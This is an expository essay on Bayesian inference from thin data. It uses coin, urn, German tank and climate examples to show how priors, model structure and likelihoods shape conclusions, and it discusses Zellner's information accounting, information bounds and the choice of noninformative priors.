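# Bayesian inference from thin data, and what a model can tell us about the world

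## What a Bayesian analysis does with very little data

Bayesian inference is a statistical method that describes uncertainty about an unknown quantity with a probability distribution and revises that distribution by a fixed rule when observations come in. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an English minister. According to *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013), his friend Richard Price presented Bayes's essay on the subject to the Royal Society on 23 December 1763, after Bayes's death, and it was printed in 1764. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, credits that memoir, by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, with the first widely read account of reasoning backwards from observed events to their causes.

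Bayes' rule gives a complete probability distribution whether the analyst has a million observations, one or none, and the analyst can read a best estimate and a range from it. This is useful in fields where observations are scarce and likely to stay so. Climate scientists have only one Earth from which to estimate how much doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet. Biologists who ask how readily life begins have one known case. Epidemiologists had to estimate the spread of COVID-19 from a few weeks of poor counts. In all these fields, a narrow range can come from the measurements or from what the analyst assumed before measuring, and readers can't tell which from the range alone.

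### One coin, one toss

A coin is enough to show how this happens. Call its chance of landing heads θ. This is a parameter, an unknown quantity in a model that the analysis tries to estimate. Before any toss the analyst gives θ a prior, a probability distribution over its possible values. A convenient family of priors for a chance is the Beta family, in which Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to

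θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1).

Beta(1,1) is a flat prior that spreads probability evenly over values of θ from 0 to 1. Beta(30,30) also centres on one half, but it puts almost all its probability between 0.3 and 0.7. In *Bayes’ rule =/= Bayesian inference*, the blogger neq1 chose Beta(30,30) for a coin that looked ordinary, with a head on one side and a tail on the other, because experience and physics made a large bias hard to believe. The prior still allowed for a small bias, such as θ = 0.4.

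Now the coin lands heads once. If θ were 0.9, the probability of that result would be 0.9; if θ were 0.3, it would be 0.3. The probability of the observed data, viewed as a function of the unknown parameter, is the likelihood, and for a single head it is simply θ. The likelihood compares values of θ (0.9 does three times as well as 0.3) but it is not itself a probability distribution over them. To get one, the analyst needs Bayes' theorem:

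posterior(θ) = prior(θ) × likelihood(θ) ÷ probability of the data.

The posterior is the distribution of the unknowns after the data are in. The divisor is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and its only job is to make the total come to 1. For the coin, multiplying the prior by θ raises the first exponent by one, so Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a+1, b). After h heads in n tosses it becomes Beta(a+h, b+n−h), and the expected chance of heads is

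(a + h) ÷ (a + b + n).

After one toss that lands heads, an analyst with a flat prior estimates the coin's probability of heads at 2/3, while an analyst with a Beta(30,30) prior estimates it at 31/61, or about 0.51. Both expected one half before the toss, and both did the arithmetic correctly, but the first now puts the probability that the coin favours heads at 75% and the second at 55%.

The figure of 2/3 is the n = 1 case of the rule of succession, which Laplace derived in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902 translation). If an event has happened n times without fail, the chance that it happens again is (n+1)/(n+2), which is the formula above with a flat prior. Taking recorded history as five thousand years of sunrises, Laplace put the odds on another one at 1,826,214 to one. He added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and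 seasons. That person's extra confidence comes from knowledge that the rule leaves out, not from having seen more sunrises.

### Why the answers meet after thousands of tosses

The expected chance of heads is a weighted average of the observed share of heads, h/n, and the prior's mean. The observed share gets weight n/(n+a+b), and the prior's mean gets the rest. The sum a+b therefore acts like a number of imaginary earlier tosses, two for the flat prior and sixty for Beta(30,30). A single real toss gets a weight of 1/3 with the flat prior and 1/61 with Beta(30,30).

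The table shows how the two priors are updated as tosses accumulate. The coin lands heads on the first toss, and its overall proportion of heads settles at 60% by the tenth.

| Tosses | Heads | Expected chance, flat prior | Expected chance, Beta(30,30) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.508 | 0.158 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.583 | 0.514 | 0.069 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.598 | 0.563 | 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.600 | 0.594 | 0.005 |
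| 10,000 | 6,000 | 0.600 | 0.599 | 0.0006 |

Once the real tosses far outnumber the imaginary ones, the gap shrinks as 1/n, while the width of each posterior shrinks only as 1/√n. After 1,000 tosses the gap is about a third of either posterior's standard deviation (0.015), and after 10,000 it is about an eighth. The two analysts still disagree, but by too little to matter to either. The textbook *Think Bayes* (Green Tea Press) shows the same effect with data on a Belgian euro coin, where a flat prior and a triangular one peaked at 50% led to identical medians and ranges.

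Philosophers have proved general versions of this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes theorems showing that, given suitable starting conditions, two coherent people must be certain that their opinions will merge as shared evidence accumulates without end. The conditions matter because a value that the prior gives zero probability stays at zero, and more data cannot distinguish between parameter values that predict the same data. A larger problem for anyone with one toss is that the theorems describe the long run, which may take too long to reach. Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* shows that a finite amount of shared evidence need not bring two ideally rational people to agreement, and can even drive them further apart.

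### What makes data thin

The number of observations is a poor guide to whether data are thin, because the prior can matter little or a lot with the same number. *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) illustrates this with a coin tossed 75 times. If 40 tosses land heads, the choice of prior hardly matters, since the estimated probability of heads is 0.53 with a flat prior and 0.52 with a Beta(30,30) prior. If all 75 land heads, the same two priors give 0.99 and 0.78.

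A 2007 paper used a survey of about 3,000 people to conclude that beautiful parents have more daughters. The share of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive respondents than among those of the rest, with a standard error of 3.3 points. A flat prior on the difference gives a 99.2% probability that attractive parents are more likely to have girls, and an even chance that the true difference exceeds 8 points. But the share of girls among births is stable at about 48.5%, and the differences researchers have found between ordinary groups of parents are around half a point or less. A prior that allows for differences of that size (centred on zero, with a standard deviation of half a point) changes the estimate to 0.2 points, give or take 0.5. A stricter prior, with a standard deviation of a tenth of a point, changes it to 0.007 points, give or take 0.1.

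Gelman and colleagues call 3,000 respondents "laughably weak" for this purpose. The same sample would be large for detecting a true difference of 5 points or more. Whether data are thin depends on how much information they contain relative to the size of the effect and the complexity of the model.

Thin data are observations so few or so noisy that reasonable priors still give clearly different answers. People will disagree about which priors are reasonable. A flat prior was never reasonable for the sex ratio, and the two informed priors give nearly the same answer. But that agreement comes from what demographers already knew about births, and the survey contributed almost nothing to it.

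### The odds form

Bayes' theorem has another form, which suits a contest between two hypotheses:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. In neq1's example, the owner of a coin claims that it lands heads 90% of the time. If the other hypothesis is that the coin is fair, one head gives a Bayes factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Four heads in five tosses raise it only to 2.1. After those five tosses, someone who started at 1,000 to 1 against the claim is still at about 480 to 1 against, while someone who started at even odds now favours the claim by about two to one.

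The ranges of plausible values also differ between the two priors. After four heads in five tosses, Beta(30,30) gives a 95% range for θ of 0.40 to 0.64, which easily excludes the owner's 0.9. The flat prior gives roughly 0.36 to 0.96, which includes it. A reader of *Bayes’ rule =/= Bayesian inference* objected that the narrower range would never persuade the owner, who clearly has a different prior. The objection is fair, because five tosses could not have excluded 0.9 by themselves, and a report that gave only the narrower range would hide this.

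The odds form makes it easier to separate the evidence from the prior. Another reader of the post recounted an example from the biologist Joseph Felsenstein, in which a probe lands on Mars, looks for little green men and finds none. A scientist who had put the odds of their existence at 1 to 4 now puts them at 1 to 12. Felsenstein wondered whether the scientist should publish the revised odds. The evidence from the probe is the Bayes factor of 1/3. A believer who started at 4 to 1 in favour could apply the same factor and arrive at 4 to 3.

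Even a Bayes factor can depend on a prior. If a hypothesis covers a range of values, the probability it gives the data is an average over that range, weighted by a prior. Compare a fair coin with a coin of unknown bias under a flat prior. Both hypotheses give a single head a probability of 1/2, so the Bayes factor is exactly 1. The toss is therefore no evidence that the coin is biased, although under the flat prior it moves the expected chance of heads from 1/2 to 2/3. That shift depends on the analyst's assumption that extreme biases are as likely as slight ones.

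### Three sources of a conclusion

Besides the data and the prior, every analysis has a structure, which consists of the assumptions that connect the parameters to the observations and to each other. For the coin, the assumptions are that θ stays the same from toss to toss and that one result does not affect the next. These assumptions are easy to overlook because people usually make them before mentioning a prior.

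Laplace worked through a small problem that separates all three. An urn holds two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white. The problem is to find the chance that a third draw will be white. Laplace considered two possibilities, one ball of each colour or two white balls, and treated them as equally probable before the draws. The mixed urn produces two white draws with probability 1/4 and the all-white urn with probability 1, so their posterior probabilities are 1/5 and 4/5. The chance of a third white draw is therefore 9/10.

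With the same draws, the probability that the next ball is white depends on the prior and the structure of the model. If a fair coin decided the colour of each ball, a mixed urn was twice as probable as an all-white one before any draws, and the answer falls to 5/6. If we drop the assumption of two balls and let the chance of white be any number from 0 to 1, with a flat prior, the answer is 3/4. If a new urn, filled by fresh coin tosses, replaces the old one before every draw, the earlier draws have no bearing on the next, and the answer is 1/2. Laplace made the same point about coins, saying that if the players change the coin at every throw, past throws tell us nothing about future ones.

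The data were two white draws in every case, but the answers range from 1/2 to 9/10. If the urn stayed the same, the draws rule out the possibility that it holds two black balls, whatever the prior. This conclusion is much weaker than "the chance is 9/10", but it depends only on the data and that one assumption about the urn.

### Inside the model and about the world

Suppose a coin lands heads four times in four tosses. If the tosses are independent with a fixed probability of heads, θ, and the prior on θ is flat, the probability that the coin favours tails is 1/32, or about 3%. This result follows from the model by arithmetic, whichever coin was tossed. Saying that a particular coin has a 3% chance of favouring tails is a claim about the world, and it requires the model's assumptions to be good enough for that coin.

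The statistician David Spiegelhalter sometimes uses a two-headed coin to show audiences that a probability can rest on a false assumption. They first judge the chance of heads to be "50–50" because they trust the person holding the coin. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, first published in 2024, Spiegelhalter argues that practically any numerical probability outside quantum physics is constructed from judgements and often doubtful assumptions, and that it seldom estimates some true quantity. Gelman, in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025), agrees but thinks the same is true of other mathematical models. The angles of a triangle drawn on the ground would add up to 180 degrees if the Earth were perfectly flat, and surveyors use geometry even though it isn't. People make deductions from a mathematical model, compare them with reality, and improve the model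 where the deductions fail.

Gelman's comparison seems right, and it also shows where thin data cause trouble, since comparing a model with reality takes observations. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) drew on 350,757 flips for the finding in its title. A model with one fixed chance of heads therefore leaves out a real influence on the result, the side that faced up before the toss, and five tosses would be too few to detect it.

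Strong data can make up for a doubtful model. Spiegelhalter's example is a British trial of the steroid dexamethasone in more than 6,000 hospital patients with COVID-19. The standard analysis assumed that patients' outcomes were independent and that everyone in a group had the same underlying risk. Both assumptions were false, but the benefit to patients on ventilators was so clear that a more realistic model would have made little difference, and doctors changed their practice. Spiegelhalter adds that if the result had been marginal, the researchers would have needed to test at length how much it depended on their assumptions.

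With thin data, nearly every result is marginal in this sense. For a coin, anyone can change the prior and redo one line of arithmetic to see how the result changes. In a climate model or an estimate of how many planets bear life, the decisive assumption may enter the calculation several steps before the published figure, where few readers would look for it. Readers then need a way to tell whether an informative answer from little evidence reflects something learned from the data or only repeats the analyst's assumptions.

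## Working out how much the data can say

Before choosing a prior, an analyst can use the likelihood, L(θ), alone to work out how far the data could change anyone's mind. The Bayes factor between two values of a parameter is the ratio of their likelihoods, so it can't exceed the highest value of L divided by the lowest. The same limit applies to hypotheses that cover a range of values, because the likelihood of such a hypothesis is an average of L over that range, and an average lies between the highest and lowest values.

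When a coin has landed heads once, L(θ) = θ, where θ is its chance of heads. If everyone agrees that θ is between 0.3 and 0.7, the cap is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. A hypothesis about the coin that started with a probability of 50% can't end up above 70%, and one that started at 1% can't end up above 2.3%. If θ could be anything from 0 to 1, there would be no cap, because a head rules out θ = 0. The cap therefore depends on which values are worth considering, but people can usually agree on a range more easily than on a whole prior.

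In the survey on beautiful parents, the only differences worth considering were those within about half a percentage point of zero. With normally distributed errors, the survey's likelihood at plus half a point is only 2.1 times its likelihood at minus half a point. By taking this first step, the researchers could have seen in one line of arithmetic that 3,000 interviews could barely distinguish between differences in that range.

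Where the likelihood is flat, the ratio is 1 and the posterior keeps the shape of the prior. This can happen over part of the range, as with the rate at which life begins, or over all of it, for parameters the data give no information about. In *Theory of Probability*, Jeffreys writes that if a measurement's standard error is greater than the whole range a hypothesis permits, the observations "do nothing to decide" between that hypothesis and one that fixes the parameter at zero. With normal errors and a best estimate inside the range, the cap is at most 1.6 when the standard error equals the range and at most 1.13 when it is twice the range.

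These ratios are the same whether the analyst works with θ or with its logarithm, whereas a prior that is flat in θ is not flat in its logarithm. The ratios are harder to use when a model has several unknowns, because the likelihood of one parameter depends on the values of the others, and averaging over the others requires priors for them.

### Zellner's bookkeeping

The cap limits what the data can contribute, but Bayes' rule might still lose some of that contribution, or add something of its own, on the way to the posterior. Zellner (1988), in *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem*, approached the question as bookkeeping. The prior and the likelihood go in. What comes out is a distribution q(θ), to be used after the data, and P(D), the overall probability of the data. Zellner measured the information in each item as the average of its logarithm, weighted by q, and looked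 for the q that brings output closest to input. The difference is

output − input = average of [log q(θ) + log P(D) − log prior(θ) − log L(θ)].

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is prior × L ÷ P(D), so the bracket is the logarithm of the ratio of q to the posterior. Its average is the relative entropy of q from the posterior, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

Relative entropy is never negative because the logarithm of any positive number x is at most x − 1. The average of log(posterior/q), weighted by q, is therefore at most the average of posterior/q, minus 1. The average of posterior/q is the total of the posterior, which is at most 1, so the average log is at most zero. Relative entropy is the negative of that average log, so it is at least zero, and it equals zero only when q is the posterior. Bayes' rule is thus the only rule for which output equals input,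 and Zellner called it 100% efficient.

The journal printed four comments alongside the paper. The physicist Edwin Jaynes welcomed the result because he thought an acceptable procedure should neither ignore any of its input nor inject false information. Solomon Kullback, who helped develop relative entropy as a statistical tool, thought the result followed immediately from known theory and saw no need for Zellner's longer proof.

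José Bernardo objected to using the average log-likelihood as a measure of information. The axioms of information theory lead to logarithms of probabilities, and a likelihood is not a probability distribution over θ, so Bernardo asked, "information about what?" Zellner replied that the average measures how spread out the likelihood is, and that the same term appears in the standard formula for the information in a posterior. Bruce Hill accepted the mathematics but doubted that information should always be conserved. Hill thought analysts should be free to revise their models and priors after seeing the data, which breaks the balance, but should then state where the violation comes from.

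Much of the result is an identity. Taking logarithms of Bayes' theorem gives

log posterior + log P(D) = log prior + log likelihood

at every value of θ, so the two sides balance under any system of averaging. What Zellner adds is that no other rule balances, and this depends on the choice of measures. Zellner's reply to the comments pointed out that giving the prior and the likelihood different weights, to reflect their quality, leads to a different rule.

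The measure also doesn't distinguish between different kinds of mistake. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, and it lands heads. Bayes' rule raises the probability that the chance is 0.9 to 0.64. An analyst who ignores the toss leaves that probability at 0.5, and the output exceeds the input by 0.06 bits (a bit is the unit used with base-2 logarithms). An analyst who counts the toss twice raises it to 0.76, and the excess is 0.05 bits. By Zellner's measure, both have added information, although the first ignored the only observation. Kullback suggested reversing the signs, in which case both have lost information.

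When data are thin, the main limitation of this way of accounting for information is that it treats the prior the same as the data. Bayes' rule processes even a made-up prior with 100% efficiency. The accounting is still useful because it also works in reverse. *Coherent Information Deletion* (Montcho, Rue and Filippone, 2026) shows that the best way to remove some data from a posterior is to divide by the likelihood of those data and rescale, which gives exactly the posterior that the remaining data would have produced. Anyone with a published posterior and its likelihood can therefore divide out all the data and recover the prior, at least wherever the likelihood is above zero.

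### An outcome can't teach more than its surprise

The same algebra limits what a single outcome can teach. The information gained from it is the relative entropy of the posterior from the prior, which *An intuition for physicists* (2022) describes as the narrowing of the distribution, in bits. Narrowing a flat distribution to half its width gains one bit, and narrowing it to a hundredth gains 6.6. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) derives the formula by putting Bayes' theorem into the definition:

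information gain = posterior average of log₂ L(θ) − log₂ P(D).

If the possible outcomes are separate and countable, L(θ) is a probability, so it is at most 1 and its logarithm is at most zero. That leaves

information gain ≤ −log₂ P(D).

The right-hand side is the surprise of the outcome. An outcome to which the analyst gave a probability of 1% has a surprise of 6.6 bits, so it can narrow the possibilities by at most the equivalent of a factor of 100. For an outcome with a probability of 10%, the limit is a factor of 10. If the analyst's opinion has moved further than this, they have made a mistake or changed the prior or the model along the way.

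The information an outcome gives about θ reaches its limit, the outcome's surprise, when every value of θ that remains possible had made the outcome certain. *Foundations of Inference* (2010) gives the extreme case, in which one possibility turns out to be true and the information gained is exactly the surprise at finding it. Most outcomes give much less information than this limit. For example, the order of a shuffled pack of cards has a surprise of about 226 bits but gives no information about the weather.

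MIT's *Inference*, a set of lecture notes by Paul Penfield, describes a hypothetical test for the gene behind Huntington's disease, with a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 1%. A person with an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the gene, and a person with no family history has a 0.01% chance. The table compares positive results for these two people with a single head from three coins.

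| Outcome | Probability beforehand | Surprise (bits) | Information gained (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, from a coin with either two heads or two tails | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Head, flat prior | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| Head, Beta(30,30) prior | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.012 |
| Positive test, affected parent | 0.505 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Positive test, no family history | 0.020 | 5.6 | 0.021 |

The positive test is far more surprising for the person with no family history, but we learn much less from it. Nearly all positives in that group are false, and the chance of carrying the gene rises only from 0.01% to 0.49%.

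That person has become less certain, since 0.49% is further from a definite answer than 0.01%. The distribution's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, rises from 0.0015 to 0.045 bits. Gureckis Lab's *A Note About Negative Information* (2021), prompted by a question from Mike Frank on Twitter, discusses whether information gain can be negative. The answer depends on the measure. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) distinguishes the drop in entropy, which can be negative for a single outcome, from relative entropy, which is never negative. The two are equal when averaged over all possible outcomes.

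### The possible posteriors average out to the prior

Before seeing the data, an analyst can work out the posterior that each possible outcome would produce. If we weight these posteriors by the probabilities of their outcomes, we get the prior back. The proof takes one line:

sum over D of P(D) × P(θ given D) = sum over D of P(θ and D) = P(θ).

With a flat prior on a coin, one head raises the expected chance of heads from 1/2 to 2/3, and one tail lowers it to 1/3. Both are equally likely, so the average is still 1/2. For the person with an affected parent, a positive test (50.5% likely) would raise the chance of carrying the gene to 98%, and a negative test (49.5% likely) would lower it to 1%. The weighted average is again 50%.

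Researchers therefore cannot expect an experiment to raise their confidence in a view, on average. If a researcher starts at 50% and thinks a study is 95% likely to raise this to 52%, the other 5% of cases must lower it to 12%. The rule is a useful check on claims of confirmation, because a result can raise a researcher's confidence only if another possible result would have lowered it.

These averages use the analyst's own probabilities for the outcomes, which may be inaccurate. *Bayesian inference does not lead you astray on average* uses the true probabilities instead. It shows that the expected logarithm of the truth's posterior probability is at least the logarithm of its prior probability. By Bayes' theorem, the expected change in that logarithm is the average of log[P(D given the truth) ÷ P(D)], which is another relative entropy and so can't be negative.

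A single observation can still mislead. Suppose we give even odds to the coin having a 0.9 or a 0.5 chance of heads, and it is in fact fair. Half the time it lands heads, which lowers the probability that it is fair from 50% to 36%, and otherwise it lands tails, which raises that probability to 83%. The guarantee also holds only if the model includes the true value and its likelihood is correct.

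### When one observation is enough

One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. The probability of observing a black swan is zero under that claim, so once one is observed, the claim's posterior probability is zero whatever its prior. A single observation rules out any hypothesis under which it is impossible.

An observation can rule out one hypothesis but only weakly distinguish among the rest. In an example from *Think Bayes*, someone picks a die at random from a box that holds dice with 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 sides, and rolls a 6. The roll eliminates the 4-sided die. Among the other four, the largest Bayes factor is 20/6, or about 3.3, for the 6-sided die over the 20-sided die, which still has a probability of 12%.

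Refutation also depends on a reliable observation. Suppose one report in a thousand of a white swan wrongly describes it as black. If all swans are white, a swan then has a 0.001 probability of being reported as black. If the rival hypothesis is that one swan in a hundred is black, a report of a black swan gives a Bayes factor of about 11 against the claim that all swans are white, which is strong evidence but does not refute it.

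When items are numbered in sequence from 1, a serial number rules out any total below it and weakly favours smaller totals among those that remain. In the Second World War, Germany numbered its tanks and their parts in sequence, and Allied analysts used the numbers on captured equipment to estimate production. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (Simon, 2023) compares the estimates with German records. For August 1942, the conventional intelligence estimate was 1,550 tanks a month, the serial-number estimate was 327, and the recorded figure was 342. For June 1940, the same three figures were 1,000, 169 and 122.

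The wartime analysts had many numbers. Suppose we have only one, a tank numbered 60, and want to know the total, N. If the numbers run from 1 to N and every tank was equally likely to be captured, the likelihood is 1/N for N of at least 60 and zero below that. The observation rules out every total under 60, whatever the prior. Above 60 the likelihood falls slowly, so that a total of 120 does half as well as a total of 60 and a total of 600 does a tenth as well. Nothing in the observation sets an upper limit, and the answer depends heavily on the prior:

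| Prior on N | Posterior median | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/N | about 120 | about 1,200 |
| Flat up to 10,000 | about 775 | about 7,700 |
| Flat up to 1,000,000 | about 7,750 | about 615,000 |

With the 1/N prior, the posterior is proportional to 1/N², and the probability that the total exceeds x is about 60/x. The median is therefore about 120, and the 95th percentile is about 1,200. With a flat prior up to a ceiling M, the posterior is proportional to 1/N between 60 and M, and its median is close to √(60 × M), so raising the ceiling a hundredfold raises the median about tenfold. With no ceiling, the sum of 1/N grows without limit, so there is no posterior.

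Under the flat prior up to 10,000, the probability of seeing exactly tank number 60 is about 0.0005, a surprise of 10.9 bits. But the observation provides only 1.3 bits of information about N. Most of the surprise comes from which tank happened to turn up, and that part would be nearly as large for any other number.

Jeffreys discussed a version of the same puzzle in which a traveller reaches an unfamiliar town and sees a tramcar numbered 100. He used the 1/N prior and found a probability of about one half that the town has no more than 200 tramcars. People who asked about the problem usually felt that twice the observed number was special, but couldn't say why. One reason is that the figure can be reached without a prior. Whatever the true total N, about half of the tanks have numbers above N/2, so the rule "N is at most twice the number seen" is right about half the time. By the same reasoning,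 "at most twenty times the number seen" is right 95% of the time, which gives an upper limit of 1,200 for tank 60. The standard unbiased estimate, which Simon also gives, is 119.

This agreement makes the first row of the table more attractive than the others, but it doesn't turn the 1/N prior into evidence. The 95% is how often the rule succeeds over many captures. Someone who already knew that no factory could have built 500 tanks would have good reason to set a limit below 1,200 in this case.

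A few more serial numbers help a lot, because with k captured tanks the likelihood of a total of N falls roughly as 1/N^k. In Simon's example, the Allies capture tanks 15, 14 and 3. A flat prior with an upper limit of 35 gives a posterior median of 19, and raising that limit to 70 raises the median only to 20. After nine more captures the data are no longer thin, and the smallest set of totals with at least 80% of the probability contains only 19 and 20.

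All these figures assume that every tank was equally likely to be captured. Simon points out that older tanks, with lower numbers, might have gone to fronts where capture was harder. An exercise in *Think Bayes* shows how much assumptions about sampling can matter. The book's version of the puzzle uses a locomotive numbered 60 and at first assumes that only one railway company operates in the area. The exercise instead assumes that there are many companies and that an observer is equally likely to see any of their locomotives. Every company with at least 60 locomotives has exactly one numbered 60, so these companies are all equally likely to own the one observed. The likelihood is therefore the same for every company size from 60 up, and the posterior has the same shape as the prior over that range.

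Hill's comment on Zellner's paper mentioned this kind of problem, in which larger things are more likely to enter the sample. Hill thought that statisticians should build the effect of size into the model and then apply Bayes' rule as usual, rather than correct for size at the end, as some do. With the locomotive, this approach shows that the single number supplies only a minimum.

### Learning from a model without new data

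When analysts can't get a second observation, processing the first or running simulations can't give them more information about θ, on average, than the first already provides. This follows from the data-processing inequality. Let D be the data and T anything computed from D, with or without random numbers. Someone who knows D learns nothing more about θ from T, so D and T together give the same information on average as D alone. That total also equals the information from T plus whatever D adds to it. Since the addition can't be negative on average, T gives at most as much information about θ as D does.

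Suppose a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. With a flat prior, the posterior for the chance of heads has a standard deviation of 0.14. A computer could simulate 10,000 more tosses with a 60% chance of heads. If the analyst counted these as real, the standard deviation would fall to 0.005, although nobody had tossed the coin again.

Yet scientists do seem to learn from models. In *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, Beisbart (2012) argues that scientists can learn about a system without observing it because a simulation is an argument that derives consequences from what they already know. A conclusion can be new to people who had not believed it before, even if it already followed from the premises.

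Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, extend this to simulations that use random numbers, which look more like experiments because nobody knows in advance what the random draws will be. They distinguish discovery, which requires contact with the world, from inference, which transforms knowledge people already have. For example, a physicist can solve an approximate version of a pendulum's equation of motion with pencil and paper, or a computer can calculate the motion in thousands of small steps. Both methods are inferences because they derive their results from the same equation without observing a pendulum.

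*Why computer simulations are not inferences* disputes this account. It agrees that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments, but contends that people neither use them nor learn from them as they do from arguments, and that they are better understood as surrogate experiments. The dispute matters less for thin data than it might seem to, because even if running a program resembles an experiment, it is an experiment on the program, and the result applies to the pendulum only if the equation describes the pendulum.

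Information theory has trouble describing what people gain from computation, because its measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer would learn nothing from a theorem if it already knew the axioms. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point to mathematicians, who derive new knowledge without outside information, and to AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games from the rules alone. They propose a measure called epiplexity for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. By this measure, computation can create information, because it reveals patterns that such an observer could not otherwise have found.

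The data-processing inequality still holds, because it concerns information about θ for someone who has already worked out everything the data and the model imply. Bayes' rule makes the same assumption, and no real analyst meets it. In the table of tank estimates, for example, anyone who accepts a flat prior up to a million and an equal chance of capture for every tank has in effect accepted a median near 7,750. Few people would see this before doing the calculation, and many would then reject the prior. They would have learned something about their own assumptions, and could reasonably change their estimate of the number of tanks without capturing another one.

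A deduction is also no more secure than its premises. If a conclusion needs four independent premises, each with a probability of 90%, the probability that all four are true is only 66%. More computing does not raise that figure. Beisbart and Norton used random numbers to estimate π/4, which is about 0.7854. Starting from the same initial value, their estimates were 0.816 with 100 numbers, 0.796 with 1,000 and 0.785 with 10,000. Using more numbers reduced the error in working out a consequence of the assumptions. A climate model run ten thousand times can likewise give a very precise average, but that precision describes only the model's output.

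## Choosing a prior when little is known

An analyst needs a prior to get a posterior, even after working out how little they can learn from the data. Some statisticians look for a rule that anyone could use to choose a prior without knowing the subject. Others reply that an analyst nearly always knows something about the quantity, and that the prior should include that knowledge.

### The principle of indifference

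The oldest rule is the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. It works well for a die, whose faces differ only in their markings, but less well when the possibilities can be listed in more than one way. In Laplace's urn problem, the answer was 9/10 for someone indifferent between the two urns and 5/6 for someone indifferent about the colour of each ball.

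For a continuous quantity, the principle leads to a flat prior, but we must still choose the scale on which it is flat. Suppose a 60-kilometre drive took between one and two hours. If every time in that range is equally probable, there is a 50% chance that the drive took less than an hour and a half. The average speed must have been between 30 and 60 kilometres an hour, and a drive of less than an hour and a half means a speed above 40. If every speed in that range is equally probable instead, the chance of that is 20/30, or about 67%.

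The two answers differ because a change of scale stretches some parts of the range and squeezes others. An event keeps its probability whatever scale describes it, so if φ is a new scale for θ,

density of φ = density of θ × |dθ/dφ|.

A flat density stays flat under a change of variable only if the derivative of one variable with respect to the other is constant, as it is between Celsius and Fahrenheit. For the drive, time is 60/v, where v is speed. The derivative has size 60/v², so a flat prior on time gives speed a density proportional to 1/v².

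The problem remains after a measurement. *comment on frame et al* (2006), a blog post by the climate scientist James Annan, considers a positive quantity X measured as 2, with a standard error of 0.5. A flat prior on X gives a 2.3% chance that X is above 3. A flat prior on X⁴ gives a 7.8% chance that X⁴ is above 81, which is the same proposition. An analyst who always chose a flat prior on the quantity of interest would have to accept both figures.

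A log-uniform prior, which gives every factor of ten the same probability, avoids this conflict. The logarithm of X⁴ is four times the logarithm of X, so a prior that is flat on one is flat on the other, and the same holds for reciprocals. The 1/N prior for the captured tank was log-uniform. But without limits at both ends, the total probability is infinite, so the prior is not a true probability distribution and is called improper. It can still give a usable posterior if the likelihood falls fast enough, as it did for the tank. Otherwise the analyst has to set limits, and the answer may depend on them.

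### Jeffreys and reference priors

Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives two analysts the same prior even if they use different scales for the parameter. The prior is proportional to √I(θ), where I(θ) is the Fisher information, the average over possible data of the squared slope of log L(θ). I(θ) is large where a small change in θ would noticeably change the probabilities of the data. Moving to a new scale φ multiplies the slope by dθ/dφ, so it multiplies √I by |dθ/dφ|, which is the same factor by which a probability density changes.

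For a coin with chance θ of heads, each toss has a Fisher information of 1/(θ(1−θ)), so the Jeffreys prior is Beta(½,½), which puts more probability near 0 and 1 than the flat prior does. After a single head, the expected chance of heads is 3/4 under the Jeffreys prior and 2/3 under the flat prior.

José Bernardo, who commented on Zellner's paper, reached a similar result by a different method. His reference priors maximise the information an analyst can expect to gain from the data. The reference prior is usually the Jeffreys prior when the model has one parameter, but with several parameters it can depend on which of them the analyst most wants to estimate.

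A drawback of these rules is that the prior depends on the experiment. Suppose the plan is to toss the coin until it first lands heads, instead of tossing it once. The Fisher information is then 1/(θ²(1−θ)), which gives a different Jeffreys prior. If the first toss lands heads, the likelihood is θ under either plan, but the expected chance of heads is 2/3 under the new plan and 3/4 under the old one. The analyst knew the same things about the coin in both cases, so it is hard to read either prior as a description of that knowledge.

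Supporters of such priors usually defend them on grounds of calibration instead, meaning that over many uses a 90% range should contain the true value about 90% of the time. The Jeffreys prior comes close to this in simple problems with one parameter.

A method that is well calibrated over many uses can still give a poor answer in a particular case. Annan and Hargreaves (2020), in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, describe someone who times a stone falling from the height of a man's head. The stopwatch reads 0.60 seconds, with a standard error of 0.25. The Jeffreys prior is flat for a measurement with normal errors, so the posterior for the true time is normal and centred on 0.60 seconds. The equation for a falling body then gives a 16% chance that the man is under 60 centimetres tall and a 16% chance that he is over 3.5 metres.

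Annan and Hargreaves used the heights of British men as the prior instead (a mean of 1.75 metres and a standard deviation of 0.07). The likelihood varies by less than 1% between 1.60 and 1.90 metres, and the posterior matches the prior to two decimal places, so the reading, though ordinary, added almost nothing to what was known about men's heights. Annan and Hargreaves accept that a flat prior does no harm when the measurement is precise. If a reading of 74.60 has a standard error of 0.25, and the prior is centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the posterior is practically the same as with a flat prior.

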